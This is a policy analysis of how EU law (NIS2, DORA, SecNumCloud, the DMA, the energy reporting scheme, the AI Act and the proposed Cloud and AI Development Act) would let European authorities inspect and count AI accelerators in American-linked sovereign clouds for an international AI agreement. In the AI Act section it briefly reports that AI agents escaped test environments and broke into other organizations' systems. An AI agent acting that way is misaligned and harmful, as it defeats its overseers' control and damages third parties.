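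In April 2025 Microsoft also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a government forced it to suspend its services. This would help, but an export order might also forbid Microsoft from handing over the copies. Partners would be safer if they already had the code and had learned to build working software from it.

Amazon claims its sovereign cloud could run indefinitely on its own, but the October test simulated a broken connection, not an order to Amazon. As the owner, Amazon could still tell its German directors to close the service. If Amazon only stopped sending software, the European staff could probably keep the existing version running with their replica of the source code, but they would have to repair it themselves.

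S3NS and Bleu would also keep running at first, but ANSSI's autonomy rule sets no minimum period. Access to Google's source code would help S3NS's engineers fix an urgent flaw, though writing new versions of the whole platform would be far beyond a company of its size.

The first problem would be missing security patches, which could make a cloud that customers reach over the internet dangerous within weeks. The operator could reduce the risk by disconnecting it from the internet or turning off vulnerable services. An isolated cluster that trains AI models for one laboratory could therefore keep running longer than a public cloud with thousands of customers.

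A shortage of chips would take much longer to matter. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 accelerators, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty accelerators and another 72 from faults in their memory. If every one of these faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been:

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

If 9% of a cluster's accelerators failed each year, about three quarters would still work after three years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because technicians can repair some faults and others disappear after a restart. The remaining chips would fall behind newer ones, but they could still do a great deal of computing.

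Even a long contract cannot make an American company break American law, so the license could end while the machines still work. Continued use of the software might then infringe copyright and conflict with ANSSI's rules. France could pass an emergency law to let the operator carry on, but it could not make engineers in the United States keep updating the software.

### What leverage does this give Washington?

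If France agreed to let international inspectors count the accelerators at S3NS and the United States objected, the US Commerce Department could immediately write to Google and require a license for every further update. S3NS would keep running, and the inspectors could finish their count long before the missing patches made the cloud unsafe. American pressure would therefore be a poor way to stop a single inspection. It would work better against a promise of ten years of inspections, because France would have to keep the promise while an important cloud deteriorated.

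Washington might also sanction the inspectors' organization, as it sanctioned the ICC. The sanctions could forbid Amazon's American managers and any US citizens working at a site in Germany to help the inspectors. Germany could still send its own officials into the building, but they would have to work without help from some of the people who know it best.

Carrying out these threats would hurt American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell sovereign clouds by promising continuity, and even one long interruption in France would give every other European customer a reason to leave. Milward told the British committee that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that there is very little argument for cutting off an ally. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward's argument is a good reason to think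 a cutoff would be against American interests, but it doesn't guarantee that the United States would not order one.

The EU could retaliate under its 2023 anti-coercion regulation, which allows it to restrict a country's services, intellectual property rights and access to public contracts. Europe could also withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The EU would need many governments to agree before it took either step, whereas Lutnick only had to send a letter.

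A cut-off would also deprive the United States of information, because Google would no longer receive the license fees and fault reports that give some idea of the size of S3NS. The United States might gain more by supplying new chips and updates only if a host state declares its facilities and admits inspectors.

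## What can European authorities already inspect, audit and count?

European authorities can already enter these data centers, even American-owned ones, to check cybersecurity, protect banks or enforce competition law. No European law requires anyone to report how many AI accelerators a site has, but a cybersecurity inspector could often work out the number from the operator's inventory.

| Rules | Who can inspect or demand information | From whom | Purpose | Does US ownership matter? |
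|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | National cybersecurity authorities | Cloud and data center companies | Cybersecurity | No |
| DORA | EU and national financial supervisors | Technology suppliers to financial companies | Keeping financial services running | A critical supplier from outside the EU needs an EU subsidiary |
| SecNumCloud | ANSSI and its evaluators | Operators that apply | Certification | Yes, US-controlled operators cannot qualify |
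| Digital Markets Act | European Commission | Mainly very large platforms | Fair competition | No |
| Data center reporting scheme | National governments and the Commission, through written reports | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy efficiency | No |
| AI Act | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Safety and legal compliance of models | No |

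### Cybersecurity inspections under NIS2

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, is the EU's main cybersecurity law. It covers medium-sized and large companies that provide certain services in the EU, including cloud computing and data centers, whoever owns them. Member states carry it out through their own laws. Germany's took effect in December 2025, and France was among the states that missed the October 2024 deadline.

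According to ENISA, authorities can check an "essential" company before anything has gone wrong, but an "important" one only afterward. A cloud company with 250 or more employees is essential. S3NS has fewer than 200, but EU size rules normally count the staff of a controlling parent too, and its parent, Thales, has tens of thousands.

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's online edition of the directive, lists on-site inspections and random checks among the authorities' powers. The firm also reproduces a passage saying that inspectors should be able to find weaknesses in hardware, encryption and networks. According to *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, companies must also protect their systems physically, which gives inspectors a reason to inspect the server halls.

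Rules the Commission added in 2024 require cloud and data center companies to keep a complete and up-to-date inventory of their assets. An inspector from the BSI, the German cybersecurity office, could ask Amazon's infrastructure company in Brandenburg for this list and compare it with the racks. If the list left out a hall of GPU servers, Amazon would have broken a security rule. However, companies can choose how detailed the inventory is. If a company listed only its servers and not each accelerator, the inspector would have to work out the number of accelerators from the server models.

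Under *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a cloud company answers only to the member state where it has its main establishment, which is normally where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity work supervises it instead, so Amazon could not avoid European supervision by managing security from Seattle. Germany and Luxembourg might both have a claim to supervise Amazon's sovereign cloud, because Amazon divided it among companies in the two countries. When Amazon opens its planned site in Portugal, the supervising state could ask the Portuguese authorities to inspect it.

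Member states must also keep a list of the companies that NIS2 covers. Each company submits its name, address, contact details, internet address ranges, sector and the countries it serves. The list doesn't include the number of accelerators, so Amazon could double the number in Brandenburg without updating its entry.

A German inspector who counted the accelerators could not simply send the figure to a treaty organization. The NIS2 directive lets authorities share confidential business information with the European Commission and other relevant authorities only where this is necessary to apply the directive, and requires them to protect the company's commercial interests. In 2026 the Commission proposed simplifying NIS2, so some of these rules may change.

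### Oversight of suppliers to banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial companies running when their technology fails. In November 2025 the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system. The list includes European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Amazon subsidiary is the Luxembourg company that signs the contracts for Amazon's sovereign cloud. Orange and Capgemini, which own Bleu, are also on the list, but Thales is not.

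One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. That authority can demand documents, enter business premises and examine the systems and devices that support services to financial companies. If the supplier does not cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

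An overseer could therefore examine the accelerators that a German bank rents in Brandenburg, but would have no reason to count those a drug company rents in the same hall.

DORA also allows inspections outside the EU. The lead authority must first conclude that it cannot do its job through the supplier's EU subsidiary or at sites in the EU. The visit must be necessary and directly related to services for European financial companies. The supplier must consent, and the foreign government must have been officially notified and not objected. The authority could inspect an Amazon operations center in Virginia on these terms, but the US government could block the visit by objecting. European legislators thus accepted that their inspectors need a foreign host's permission, which makes it harder for them to object if other states insist on the same rule.

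A supplier based outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical, or financial companies may no longer use it. This gives European supervisors a company they can reach directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had such subsidiaries.

S3NS is not on the list of critical suppliers, but its financial customers subject it to some oversight. When a bank or insurer uses a cloud for a critical or important function, DORA requires a contract that lets the customer and its supervisor inspect the provider. Insurers and the online bank Qonto are moving to S3NS, so French financial supervisors could probably inspect its data centers on site. Financial companies must also keep a register of their technology contracts. It records the countries where suppliers store and process data, but not how many machines they use.

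### ANSSI's audits

SecNumCloud gives the French authorities a more detailed view of S3NS than an ordinary NIS2 inspection probably would, because evaluators can check its equipment inventory, including any accelerators, at the yearly audit. They have this access because S3NS applied for the qualification, and ANSSI could not use the scheme to inspect an operator that had never applied. If S3NS refused an audit, it could lose the qualification and the customers who need it. No company that Amazon controls can qualify, so the audit is most useful for the French-owned sites, where American authorities have the least direct control.

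The French government has stronger powers over operators of vital importance, such as major power companies. Under the defense code, it can order checks of these operators' most important information systems, whether or not the operators want a certificate. If one of these systems ran in a cloud, the check could extend to the cloud operator.

### Inspections under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, treat their customers and competitors. Commission officials may enter any of a company's premises and examine and copy its business records, according to *Chapter 5* in the edition of the act published by Prighter, a compliance company. The European Union's official text also lets them demand explanations of IT systems, algorithms and data handling, and question any member of staff.

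If a company resists an inspection that the Commission has ordered, the member state must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a court's permission for this. The judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. A company that refuses entry risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Amazon would therefore have little chance of keeping Commission officials out of its Brandenburg data centers if they had a proper reason to inspect them.

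Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, and the Commission has been investigating since November 2025 whether to add their clouds. On June 25, 2026, it told both companies that its preliminary view was that it should. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) explains that AWS and Azure do not meet the act's numerical thresholds, but are the two largest cloud services in the EU and are expensive for customers to leave. The Commission also thinks their AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor for buyers. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026) warned that the move could anger Washington.

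Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission had a draft decision to designate the two cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). On November 30, Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (2026) cited two people who said the designation was coming. The Commission had still not announced it in early December, according to Pritchard's *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (2026). The companies would have six months to comply after designation.

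The designation would give the Commission more reasons to inspect cloud sites, because it would have new obligations to enforce there. Amazon would probably struggle to keep its sovereign cloud out of the designation, since the act's rules for counting users bar companies from treating services as distinct mainly because of geography. Bleu is in a different position because Microsoft supplies its software but does not control the company.

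A DMA inspection would still be poorly suited to counting accelerators. The act measures the size of a cloud by its number of users, and officials investigating whether AWS makes it hard for customers to leave would want contracts, prices and technical documents. The Commission must generally use what it collects only to enforce the act, so it could not order an inspection just to prepare a declaration.

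### The EU's register of data centers

Europe's closest equivalent to a register of AI facilities is a reporting scheme under energy law. The Commission set it up in March 2024 through Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which supplements the Energy Efficiency Directive. The scheme covers data centers whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Operators had to report to a European database, directly or through a national system, by September 2024, and must do so by May 15 each year from 2025.

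For each site, they report:

- its name, municipality, owner and operator, and whether it serves one company or rents space to several
- the floor area and the power demand of the installed computing equipment
- the electricity and water it uses, its renewable energy and any waste heat it supplies to others
- the processing capacity of its servers, its storage capacity and its data traffic

No entry gives the number or model of accelerators. Operators report server capacity, but they base it on an efficiency test designed for general-purpose processors, so it is a poor measure of GPU capacity, which provides most of the computing in an AI data center.

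Power demand is more useful. At roughly 1 kilowatt for each H100 accelerator, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for satellite detection, the threshold corresponds to:

500 kilowatts / 1 kilowatt per H100 = 500 H100s

A site with 300 H100s and little other equipment would not have to report, although the strictest proposed AI agreement would cover a site with 16. Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, but even this is far more power than 16 accelerators use. For a larger site, the reported power limits how many accelerators could run at full power. A data center with 20 megawatts of computing equipment might hold 20,000 H100s or none, but it could not run 50,000 at full power, so a state that declared 50,000 there would have made a mistake.

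Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection do not have to report. This exemption would cover a separate military data center, but not a sovereign cloud that serves both a defense ministry and ordinary companies.

According to the Commission's technical assessment, only about a third of the data centers thought to be large enough to have to report did so in the first round. Some governments were slow to put the underlying directive into national law, and operators had to collect figures that many had never measured. Defense sites were exempt, so military secrecy does not explain the missing reports. An AI declaration that relied on companies' own reports could have similar gaps at first, even if no company cheated.

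Rented sites are harder to report completely because the landlord and the tenant each hold part of the information. In the colocation centers where Amazon began its sovereign cloud, the landlord knows the building's power supply and cooling, while Amazon knows what its servers can do. American ownership does not change the duty to report, and licensing software to a French operator does not make Google responsible for reporting that operator's building.

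The Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU, and must keep reports from individual data centers confidential. Researchers, satellite analysts and whistleblowers therefore cannot look up whether the Brandenburg site is in the database and point out if it is missing. Still, the database would be a good start for a government preparing a declaration, because it already links many large sites to the companies that own and operate them.

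### Powers over AI models

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models on the European market, such as the models behind chatbots. Their duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model through its programming interface or by other means, including access to the source code. It can also make the provider reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

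These duties apply to American and European providers alike. A cloud operator that only rents accelerators to a model's provider does not become responsible for the model. If a French company trained a model on S3NS's cloud and sold it, the Commission would send its questions to that company, not S3NS.

Some of the answers would help with an AI agreement. Providers must document how much computation they used for training, and notify the Commission if it exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in training, so a model at this threshold would need:

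10<sup>25</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 accelerator-days

About 3,200 H100s could do this in three months. The notification therefore shows that somebody used a large cluster, but the provider does not have to say where the cluster is. If the Commission already suspected a particular site, it could compare the figure with the power available there.

The rules on general-purpose models concern data centers only indirectly. Providers of the most capable models must protect the physical infrastructure that the models run on, so the Commission can ask how they secure it, but these rules do not give it a right to enter a data center. A partial exception applies when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Commission's AI Office then has a market surveillance authority's powers over the product, including the power to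 enter business premises. Officials might be able to use that power to visit a server hall, but only to check whether the product complies with the act.

The Commission may soon find out how far its powers extend. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers these tests.

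If the Commission goes ahead, it will probably ask for records of what the agents did and how the companies contained them. That would come close to checking an AI workload, but the investigators would be reconstructing an incident that the companies had already disclosed, mostly from the companies' own records. An inspector under an AI agreement might have to find out whether a cluster was secretly training a model.

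### Foreign inspectors and national security

Some provisions of these laws could help admit foreign inspectors or check what an AI workload is doing, although European legislators wrote none of the laws for either purpose. Under the DMA, the Commission can appoint outside auditors and experts, and the article on inspections does not require them to be EU citizens, so an American or Chinese chip specialist could in theory join an inspection. But the specialist would work for the Commission, not a foreign government, and the Commission's written authorization must state the inspection's subject and purpose.

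DORA lets the EU's financial authorities make arrangements with foreign supervisors on technology risks. The authorities can use these arrangements to develop common practices for reviewing suppliers' controls, but they do not give a foreign supervisor the right to enter a European data center.

The powers to examine technology have similar limits. A NIS2 inspector can check whether a cloud encrypts its data properly, and a DMA official can ask how its algorithms work. Neither could use these powers to see a customer's model on Amazon's Nitro servers, because Amazon designed those servers so that its own operators can't see it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can test a model once it knows the model exists, but it might not learn what else the provider is training.

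Member states' control over national security is a harder problem than the wording of any single inspection power. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under NIS2, governments do not have to supply information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests. The directive does not apply to public bodies that work in defense or national security, and governments can exempt companies that serve only those bodies from its main security duties and the related inspections. Germany could, for example, exempt a company hired to run an AI cloud solely for its defense ministry.

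In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecommunications data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a government from EU law. France would therefore have trouble exempting an ordinary commercial cloud from NIS2 just because foreign spies might be interested in it. But the ruling does not give the Commission a general power over military computing, so if the EU wanted to declare all the accelerators on its territory, it would need each government to supply the figures for its defense sites.

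## What would the EU's proposed cloud law change?

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on June 3, 2026. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, agree on a text.

If the EU adopted the proposal unchanged, public bodies could generally buy only cloud services that a national authority had recognized at one of four Union assurance levels. These levels grade how well a service resists foreign control. The clouds that Amazon and Microsoft own could probably reach level 1 and perhaps level 2. S3NS and Bleu could probably reach level 3 but not level 4, because Google and Microsoft control the development of the software these two services use. European authorities would also gain new reasons to inspect cloud sites, but operators would have no new duty to declare how many accelerators they have.

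### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for each level. A provider has to meet every criterion for its own level and the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the provider | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed, with safeguards | EU control, or control from an approved country | EU control only |
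| Staff | Technical support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | All staff in the EU, with EU citizens available if the customer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign sanctions | No test | A foreign owner must not make the provider apply them | The same test for owners from approved countries | Does not arise, because foreign owners cannot qualify |
| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed, with source code audits and a migration plan | Allowed, with the same checks | Foreign companies must not control its development |
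| Who checks | The provider, then a national authority | An independent auditor, then a national authority | The same as level 2 | The same as level 2 |

Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. CADA sets no fixed limits on foreign shareholdings, unlike SecNumCloud, which has limits of 24% and 39%. Auditors would instead examine every owner with a stake of at least 5%, along with vetoes, board appointments, loans and important supply contracts.

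At Level 1, the lowest level, the only test of foreign law concerns software vulnerabilities. A foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that its home country does not require it to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required this since 2021, but the United States has no general law of this kind. Even Level 1 would therefore probably exclude a Chinese-owned cloud, but not an American-owned one.

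The sanctions test at level 2 has an exception for measures that are legitimate under EU or national law. A level 2 provider would have to be able to keep serving a Belgian laboratory that only the United States had sanctioned, but could cut it off if the EU sanctioned it too.

### Who would have to buy at each level?

Each government would have a year after the law enters into force to identify the public activities that matter for public order. These could be in sectors such as energy, health care and transport, or in defense, policing and border control. The government would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, and all other public bodies would need at least level 1. For example, a government might require level 3 for police records, while a town library's booking system would need only level 1.

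The European Commission expects most public services would not need the highest levels, but it could overrule a government whose choice it considered inadequate. A public body that had to change its provider would have at most 12 months to do so. A public body could buy an unrecognized service if no suitable recognized one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

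Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, says governments might choose different levels for similar activities. It also warns that public authorities may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

Private companies could generally keep buying whatever cloud services they liked. Those in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. But an AI company could rent thousands of accelerators from an unrecognized cloud, and a provider with no public-sector customers would have little reason to apply for recognition. CADA would therefore miss much of the computing capacity that an AI agreement would need to cover.

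### Where would Amazon and Microsoft fit?

No authority can assess a service against these criteria yet, so any placement is an inference from the draft and what the companies have published about their services.

| Service | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's public cloud | Possible, with tighter data rules | Unlikely without reorganizing support | No, unless the Commission approves the United States | No |
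| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Likely, if usage data stays in the EU | Uncertain | No, unless the Commission approves the United States | No |
| S3NS | Yes | Likely | Likely, with changes to staffing and support | No |
| Bleu | Likely | Likely, once certified | Likely, once certified and with the same changes | No |

Microsoft could have trouble meeting even level 1, which would require customer data, including automatic records of how customers use the service, to stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly required otherwise. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary also includes Switzerland and allows some transfers outside Europe for security. For level 2, all technical support would have to start and take place in the EU, so an engineer in Seattle could not provide it even under European supervision.

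Amazon's sovereign cloud is closer to level 2 because its operating staff and equipment are already in the EU. To reach it, Amazon would have to stop sending its global teams any data about individual customers' usage and change how its European staff consult specialists abroad. CADA would probably not stop Amazon's American managers from receiving a count of the machines in Brandenburg.

The foreign ownership test would be harder for Amazon to pass. The European Commission wants auditors to look for evidence that a foreign-controlled provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with foreign requests for data or disruption. The Nitro System gives Amazon a good argument that it is technically unable to comply with requests for data. But Amazon can lawfully instruct its German directors to close the service, so an auditor who took "legally" literally would have to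 reject it. A more lenient auditor might accept the contracts and the separate control plane as sufficient, since the Commission describes its list of evidence as indicative. The Commission could later adopt more detailed audit rules that might settle the question.

The Commission writes in the proposal that the services that providers have tailored to European concerns do not address the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption. It still left levels 1 and 2 open to these services.

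### Can a European-owned cloud pass with American software?

A European sovereign cloud built on US technology could probably qualify at level 3. According to the Commission's notes for auditors, joint ventures between an EU company and a foreign one "can qualify for this level". This most likely means level 3, because the note follows a requirement that level 3 providers using foreign software show that their licenses contain no unjustified restrictions. S3NS and Bleu fit this description well.

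Auditors would still have to check whether Google or Microsoft controls the operator in some other way. One warning sign in the notes is an important, very long-term supply agreement combined with structural links between the companies. Google appears to have a non-voting minority stake in S3NS, and Microsoft has no shares in Bleu. But the long-term license that reassured the Commission in its 2023 merger decision could now count as evidence of dependence. Both operators would probably still pass, because depending on a supplier doesn't necessarily give that supplier control of the company.

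Their existing arrangements would not meet level 3, which is stricter than SecNumCloud in two respects. All staff who help provide the service, including subcontractors' staff, would have to be EU citizens, so a British engineer living in Paris would not qualify. Companies under foreign control also could not provide technical support. SecNumCloud allows supervised support from abroad, but level 3 would bar support even from Google's employees in Paris. Google could presumably still supply updates, although the draft does not clearly distinguish supplying software from supporting it.

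The migration plan could be even harder. A provider would have to identify alternative software, or at least something that kept basic functions running, and test switching to it. S3NS would need to show that it could replace almost its entire cloud if the United States restricted Google's software.

Bleu would also need a cybersecurity certificate. ENISA has worked on a European certification scheme for cloud services since 2019, but the EU has not adopted it. National schemes would count in the meantime, so SecNumCloud would be the obvious choice for Bleu.

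At level 4, a foreign company must not be able to significantly influence how the software develops, which security flaws get fixed or whether the product continues. S3NS can reject an update from Google, but it cannot decide what Google writes next. To control the software's development, S3NS would have to take over a copy and develop it independently. In its own scoring, Abilian similarly credits Bleu and S3NS with being able to run temporarily after a cutoff, but not with full autonomy.

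Level 4 is especially hard to apply to AI clouds. The criteria exclude hardware, so a provider could use American accelerators. But the criteria include software, and Nvidia's accelerators need drivers and programming tools that Nvidia writes. If an auditor applied the rule to every component, no cloud with Nvidia accelerators could reach level 4, even if its owners were all European. If the auditor ignored these components, a level 4 cloud could still depend on an American company for both its chips and the software to run them.

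### Could the Commission approve the United States?

Under Article 18, the Commission could let companies controlled from an approved country apply for level 3. The country would have to meet six conditions.

| Condition | Could the United States meet it? |
|---|---|
| The EU has decided that the country protects personal data adequately | Partly, because the decision covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework |
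| Its authorities cannot use control of a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with EU rules | Doubtful, because of CLOUD Act warrants and intelligence directives |
| It has no measures to make a provider interrupt service or apply foreign sanctions | No, because of US sanctions law |
| It has no measures to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology | No, because of US export controls |
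| It keeps its market open to EU cloud services | Arguably |
| It gives EU providers equivalent access to public cloud contracts | Open to dispute |

The United States clearly fails the conditions on sanctions and technology. The June order against Anthropic's models showed the failure on technology. Congress could in theory exempt European clouds from both sanctions and export controls, but it would give up the leverage that makes these measures useful to Washington.

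Read literally, the conditions would also exclude some of Europe's closest partners. British sanctions, for example, bind British companies and do not always match the EU's. The Commission discussed its plans with Britain, Japan and Switzerland while preparing the proposal, so it may have had such countries in mind, but it would probably have to interpret the conditions generously to approve any of them.

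That flexibility could also make approval of the United States a subject for trade negotiations. A committee of member state representatives would vote on the Commission's decision and could block it. If the Commission approved the United States and the country later stopped meeting the conditions, the Commission would have to suspend, amend or repeal the approval. Even with the United States approved, Amazon would have to meet the other level 3 criteria, including the rule that all staff be EU citizens.

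### What could auditors and inspectors see?

At level 1, a provider would assess its own service and publish a statement that it complied. A national authority would then review the evidence, except for small and medium-sized providers, whose statements would count automatically across the EU.

At levels 2 to 4, the provider would choose and pay an independent auditor, whose fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all relevant data and premises, and an auditor would have to review the findings every year. The evidence could include:

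- the street address of every site
- a register of the equipment and software behind the service
- records identifying servers and their locations
- hardware invoices with proof of delivery

These documents would be much more useful for checking a declaration than Amazon's existing certificates. An auditor who found invoices for 50 GPU servers that the register didn't list would have good reason to ask where the servers were. But the auditor would be checking that the equipment was in the EU, and would not have to count every accelerator.

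The provider would also have to give the national authority all the evidence it had given the auditor. Before recognizing the service, the authority would send that evidence to its counterparts in the other 26 member states, which would have 60 days to object. If Germany later left a server hall in Brandenburg out of a declaration, another EU government might be able to notice. Countries outside the EU would not have access to the evidence, and the public register would list recognized services but not their equipment.

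Article 26 would let the responsible national authority inspect business premises, copy or seize information, and question staff. In some countries it might have to ask a court to order the inspection. Authorities already have similar powers under NIS2, but the new ones would apply to suspected breaches of CADA. An authority could inspect a provider it suspected of hiding a server hall from the auditor, but it could not order an inspection just to get a count for an AI treaty.

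Article 15 would require the European Commission to monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and needs, and the gap between the two. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, so it needs a way to measure progress. But the article does not mention accelerators or require operators to report anything, and an EU-wide total would not show what any one building contained.

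### One cloud in four countries

Under Article 25(4) of CADA, only the state where a provider has its main establishment could enforce the law's sovereignty rules. If Amazon opened its planned sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal and then applied for level 2, the enforcing state would depend on where Amazon has its main establishment, not on where the sites are. Its German companies run the sovereign cloud, and its Luxembourg company signs the contracts.

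The authorities would first have to decide which company was the provider. CADA defines the provider as the legal entity that provides the service, which could mean the Luxembourg company that promises the service to customers or a German company that delivers it. They would then have to find the head office or registered office from which the provider exercised its main financial functions and operational control. The financial functions might be in Luxembourg, but the people who run the cloud are in Germany.

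Germany therefore seems more likely to be the competent state, but Amazon could influence this by choosing which company applied. The proposal appears to have no separate procedure for settling a dispute between Germany and Luxembourg over competence. Other states could object to a draft recognition, but only over whether the service met the criteria for its level, and the Commission could settle that dispute.

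If Portugal suspected that Amazon had misreported the equipment at the Portuguese site, it could not open its own CADA investigation. Article 28 would let the authority in a state of "destination" ask the competent authority to investigate, and it would normally get an answer within two months. The draft does not define destination, but it probably means a state where public bodies use the service, so Portugal might not qualify just by hosting some of the servers. Portugal could also take its suspicion to the Commission, which could make the same request.

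Germany, by contrast, would have the authority to investigate, but its officials could not simply enter a building in Portugal. Germany could ask Portugal for information under Article 27, and Portugal would normally have to respond within two months. The article mentions exchanging information but does not expressly cover joint inspections. Portugal could still enter the site alone under its criminal law or another law that gave it the power.

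CADA would divide authority inside the EU much as existing law divides it between a host state and a home state. S3NS and Bleu would be simpler cases because the companies and their data centers are all in France, so French authorities would be responsible for all of them.

### Who supports the proposal?

LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reports that American providers are adapting their services to European demands while trying to influence the law. It reported on November 27 that the draft favored their European competitors, but that the final text might not.

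*Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe* reported that an American technology lobby group warned stricter European rules could cost taxpayers and businesses up to €115 billion over ten years. That would be €11.5 billion a year, or nearly a fifth of the European cloud market's value in 2024. The estimate is an upper limit from a group whose members would lose business, so it is weak evidence of the likely cost. Before publishing the proposal, the Commission held roundtables with the American Chamber of Commerce and with the heads of European cloud companies.

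European providers would gain from levels 3 and 4, but not equally. S3NS and Bleu would benefit if governments chose level 3 for most of their sensitive work. A provider that developed its own software would have more to gain from level 4, where it would not have to compete with S3NS and Bleu.

Lawyers differ over how restrictive the proposal is. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as based on risk and procurement rather than on excluding foreign providers. Inside Global Tech emphasizes that level 3 requires European ownership and control unless the Commission approves the owner's country. Both descriptions are accurate. How restrictive the law would be in practice would depend on how often governments chose levels 3 and 4.

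The member states have already supported common criteria in principle. In December 2025, the Council asked for criteria that would address foreign laws in "highly critical use cases", according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The Commission went further and proposed a minimum level for nearly all public bodies, so some governments may try to narrow the law. A 2025 parliamentary report had called for CADA and a definition of sovereign cloud, and in November 2026 members of Parliament were pressing to reduce dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *Les eurodéputés veulent réduire la dépendance au cloud non européen* (2026).

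CADA was still a proposal in early December 2026, and Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be among the main points of dispute between Parliament and the Council. The law would not apply until a year after it entered into force. If that happened at the start of 2028, governments would have until early 2029 to finish their first risk assessments, and a ministry could then take up to another year to change its provider.

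## Which state could credibly declare these facilities?

The host state could make the most credible declaration of a sovereign cloud's hardware, because it can require the site's operator to report and can inspect the site to verify the report. The United States could support this with its own list of the sites that Amazon and Microsoft own, but it knows much less about S3NS and Bleu. An agreement would have to specify which state declares which facilities, or some chips would be double-counted or left out.

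### Are these clouds large enough to matter?

The strictest detailed threshold is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Its limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as computing speed, so states would also have to declare any group of AI chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips in the same building count as one group, presumably even if different customers rent them.

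The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has offered Nvidia's L4 accelerators since May 7, 2026, as AWS (2026) announced. The L4 is a modest chip, better suited to running finished models than to training large ones. Each has 24 gigabytes of memory, and a server holds up to eight:

1,280 / 24 ≈ 53.3

Fifty-four L4s, or seven full servers, would therefore pass the threshold on memory, but passing it on speed would take about 131 L4s. A cloud that rents L4s to customers across the EU very probably has more than seven such servers, so there would almost certainly be something to declare in Brandenburg.

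A day earlier, AWS (2026) had announced much stronger servers for one of its American government regions. Each server has eight Nvidia Blackwell accelerators and 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so a single one would pass the threshold. If AWS brought the same servers to Brandenburg, one delivery could change the site's importance.

For now, the sovereign cloud's services suit running models better than training very large ones. Customers can run training jobs with SageMaker, AWS's set of tools for building models, according to AWS. But AWS's *How Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2) differs* lists Capacity Blocks, which reserve a cluster of accelerators for a fixed period, as unsupported. Customers can also use ready-made models through Amazon Bedrock. In September 2026 it added Google's Gemma 4, the first family of downloadable models on the sovereign cloud, according to 최's *AWS, 유럽 소버린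 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (2026). Amazon's AI assistant, Quick, was still missing from the service list that month, as Dina noted in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* (2026).

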